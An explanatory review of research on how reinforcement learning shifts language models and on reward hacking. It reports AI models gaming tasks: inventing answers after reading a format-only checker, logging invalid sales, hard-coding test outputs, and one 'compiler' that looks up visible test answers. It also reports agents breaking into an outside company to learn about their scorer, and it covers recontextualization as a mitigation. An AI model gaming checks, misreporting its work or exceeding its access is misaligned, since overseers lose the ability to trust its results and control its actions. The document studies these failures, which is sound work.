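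The team then tested how much these few positions mattered by generating the answer with one model but taking the next token from the other wherever their predictions differed strongly.

| Version | Tokens inserted | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's, into the base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's, into the trained model's answers | 29 (5%) | 26% → about 8% |
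| DAPO | Trained model's, into the base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's, into the trained model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → about 8% |

Swapping in fewer than 40 tokens from the other model was enough to give the base model the full benefit of SimpleRL's training, or to remove that benefit from the trained model. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps allowed, so no single token was responsible. Most of the inserted base-model tokens looked reasonable, and some meant much the same to a human reader as the tokens they replaced.

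Reinforcement learning mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with a large change, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

This is good evidence about how the models gained their skill in mathematics, but weaker evidence about rare dangers. If a token goes from never appearing to appearing 1% of the time, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0035, which the team would count as a low-divergence position, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite. The team chose Jensen–Shannon divergence partly because it avoids such extreme values. This makes the averages more stable, but it also makes the changes that matter most for safety hard to see.

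A small share of changed tokens can also add up to a large divergence. DAPO's 280 changed tokens came from answers of about 3,600 tokens. If each of the 280 contributed half a nat, an answer's total divergence would be 140 nats, seven times the budget with which the teacher went silent in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

### More gaming after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning training changes how often models exploit a flawed task. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. Four of them give an idea of the range:

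- In data entry, one task file is empty, and the checker looks only at the format of the answers. A model games the task by inventing an answer without reporting the problem.
- In sales, the valid sales fall short of a quota. A model games the task by recording an invalid sale to reach it.
- In customer service, the model must share a link where customers can rate it. A model games the task by withholding the link more often from angry customers.
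- In programming, one of the tests expects a wrong output. A model games the task by writing code that passes all the tests, including the wrong one.

In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the program that checked its work, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo 3. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with increases of 32% to 170% relative to the earlier rate. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other trained models. The next smallest was 56%.

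Gaming increased by an average of 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. This fits the training data, which included many coding problems.

Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. The researchers had no access to the frontier models' training data, so they could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or encouraged a style of reasoning that leads to them. They also did not measure KL divergence, so the results show that behaviour got worse but not how far the models had moved by then.

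More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed their tasks more often at high effort, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Telling a model not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Some gaming remained, and developers can give this instruction only if they know the exploit in advance.

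### Training against a flawed reward with a KL penalty

A more controlled experiment shows that a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward under a KL penalty. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01. In the Boat Race game, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designer wants it to complete laps, but the models learned to step back and forth over one tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible score rose to about 22, while the hidden score for completing laps ended near zero, out of a possible 50 or so.

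Çağatan and Zhao conclude that optimisation failed to improve the hidden score. The result seems milder than that, because they report hidden scores of about −23 and −29 for the untrained models. Training therefore improved both the hidden and visible scores, but it improved the visible one much more. True utility did not fall below its starting level, but the models settled on a poor strategy.

The models stayed there because GRPO learns by comparing answers within a sampled group. They found the trick at once and never sampled a full lap, so no group contained a better answer. In a similar game, neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a finer method of assigning credit to individual steps helped. The experiments used only one strength of KL penalty, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the trick or just prevented learning.

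### Long programming tasks

The gap between passing the tests and doing the job can become very large in long projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see a specification and tests for individual features. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query.

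Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. Across all runs, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although project size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

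One agent produced a "compiler" of 2,900 lines that looked up the correct output for each visible test. Most failures were less blatant, such as features that worked alone but did not share information. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. This seems too broad, because weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that many failures came from a lack of skill. Whatever the cause, a developer who saw only the results of the visible tests would think the program was finished.

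Further attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the gap was largest when the researchers always kept the version that had passed the most visible tests. This selection method resembles best-of-n with a flawed scorer. The study compares finished agents and doesn't isolate the effect of their training.

An agent can also try to find out about its scorer. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into an outside company during a July evaluation seemed to be looking mainly for information about how their scorer worked.

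### How a close model can behave differently

The evidence that trained models stay close to their base models is compatible with the evidence that they game their rewards, because a few tokens can determine what the rest of an answer is about. Suppose a coding agent writes 5,000 tokens and at one point chooses between repairing a function and hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect. The base model chooses hard-coding 1% of the time, and the trained model does so 90% of the time. This choice adds 3.8 nats of KL divergence, and the remaining tokens add none if the trained model writes what the base model would have written after the same choice. The models then differ at only one of the 5,000 positions, but 90% of the trained model's programs are useless.

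The explanation fits the token-swapping experiment, in which a few reasonable-looking tokens determined whether an answer was right. However, none of these studies traced gaming to particular tokens. *Sparse but Critical* and the work by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues both included models trained from Qwen 2.5 32B, but not the same ones, and they measured different things.

Contributors to an online discussion have argued about how much safety comes from staying near the base model. The opening post imagines a device that brings about any outcome its owner describes. When asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, the device blows up the building and throws her out. The post observes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions like this, and that language models seldom do. It suggests that this is partly because newer training methods move probability from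 worse actions to better ones in small steps. A model trained this way would not blow up a building unless similar actions had already succeeded in training.

The reply, as described earlier, is that a KL penalty does little to restrain plans. The opening post partly concedes this, noting that the aim should be to limit changes in outcomes, while the methods limit changes in the probabilities of actions. Its condition about earlier success is also less reassuring when the training tasks are flawed, because similar actions may well have succeeded in them. For example, an agent that learned to hard-code outputs in a thousand small exercises would not have to change its behaviour much to do the same in a large project.

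In a separate discussion of whether trained models will stay close to their base models, one contributor thinks reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing habits because those changes are the easiest to make, and that enough training could create entirely new behaviour. Another cites a model with 1.5 billion parameters that, after long training, always solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. If this is right, current models may have changed little partly because their training has been limited, and longer training could move them further.

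### Changing the prompt instead

A developer who suspects that the reward encourages some bad behaviour can strengthen the KL penalty, but this also slows useful learning. A technique called recontextualization leaves the reward alone and changes the instructions that accompany each answer. For a reward that might encourage lying, it works as follows:

1. The model writes answers to prompts that ask it to be honest.
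2. The usual reward scores the answers.
3. The program replaces the request for honesty with a neutral prompt, or with one that tells the model to lie.
4. Training reinforces the high-scoring answers as responses to the new prompt.

When a training prompt permits or requests a lie, rewarding an honest answer teaches the model to be honest even under such prompts. If an undetected lie scores well instead, the model learns to lie mainly where the prompt allows it, so lying is less likely to spread to prompts that ask for honesty.

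Recontextualization's developers compared it with KL penalties by training Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to write emails. The reward model was trained using a lie detector that caught only 70% of lies, and it gave higher scores to undetected lies than to the truth. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. Recontextualization, which here meant generating answers with prompts that asked for honesty and then training on those answers with neutral prompts, lowered it by 1.7 points. A strong enough KL penalty could also prevent the increase, but the model then gained less reward than it did with recontextualization. Recontextualized models also received the highest true reward, which counted every deceptive answer as zero.

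The technique also helped with programming problems in which one of three visible tests was wrong. The developers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on high-scoring answers picked from several samples. With ordinary prompts, about a third of the resulting solutions gave the wrong output that the faulty test required. With the technique, the model wrote its answers under an instruction not to hard-code tests and was then trained on them with an instruction to pass the tests by any means. That share fell to about 11%, and more than 53% of solutions were correct.

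Part of the effect in the email experiment came from smaller updates. After the program swaps the prompt, the model would no longer naturally write the same answers, so clipping blocks more of the change. Even random instructions helped somewhat, although the instruction's meaning also mattered.

Recontextualization also has drawbacks. With a better lie detector, which caught 95% of lies, ordinary training was already safe and cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%. Recontextualization cut it only to 6.0% and lost about a tenth of the true reward. In the experiment with the weaker detector, recontextualization also made the model worse at following instructions. The model's accuracy on a standard test began at 68% and stayed near 65% with ordinary training, but fell to about 51% in the worst recontextualized run.

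The developer still has to guess what kind of misbehaviour the reward might encourage, but the guess can be vague. In another test, an instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the specific cheat. The experiments were short, with about 300 training steps in the email test. Its developers warn that the protection might weaken over longer runs if the model starts behaving the same way under both prompts.
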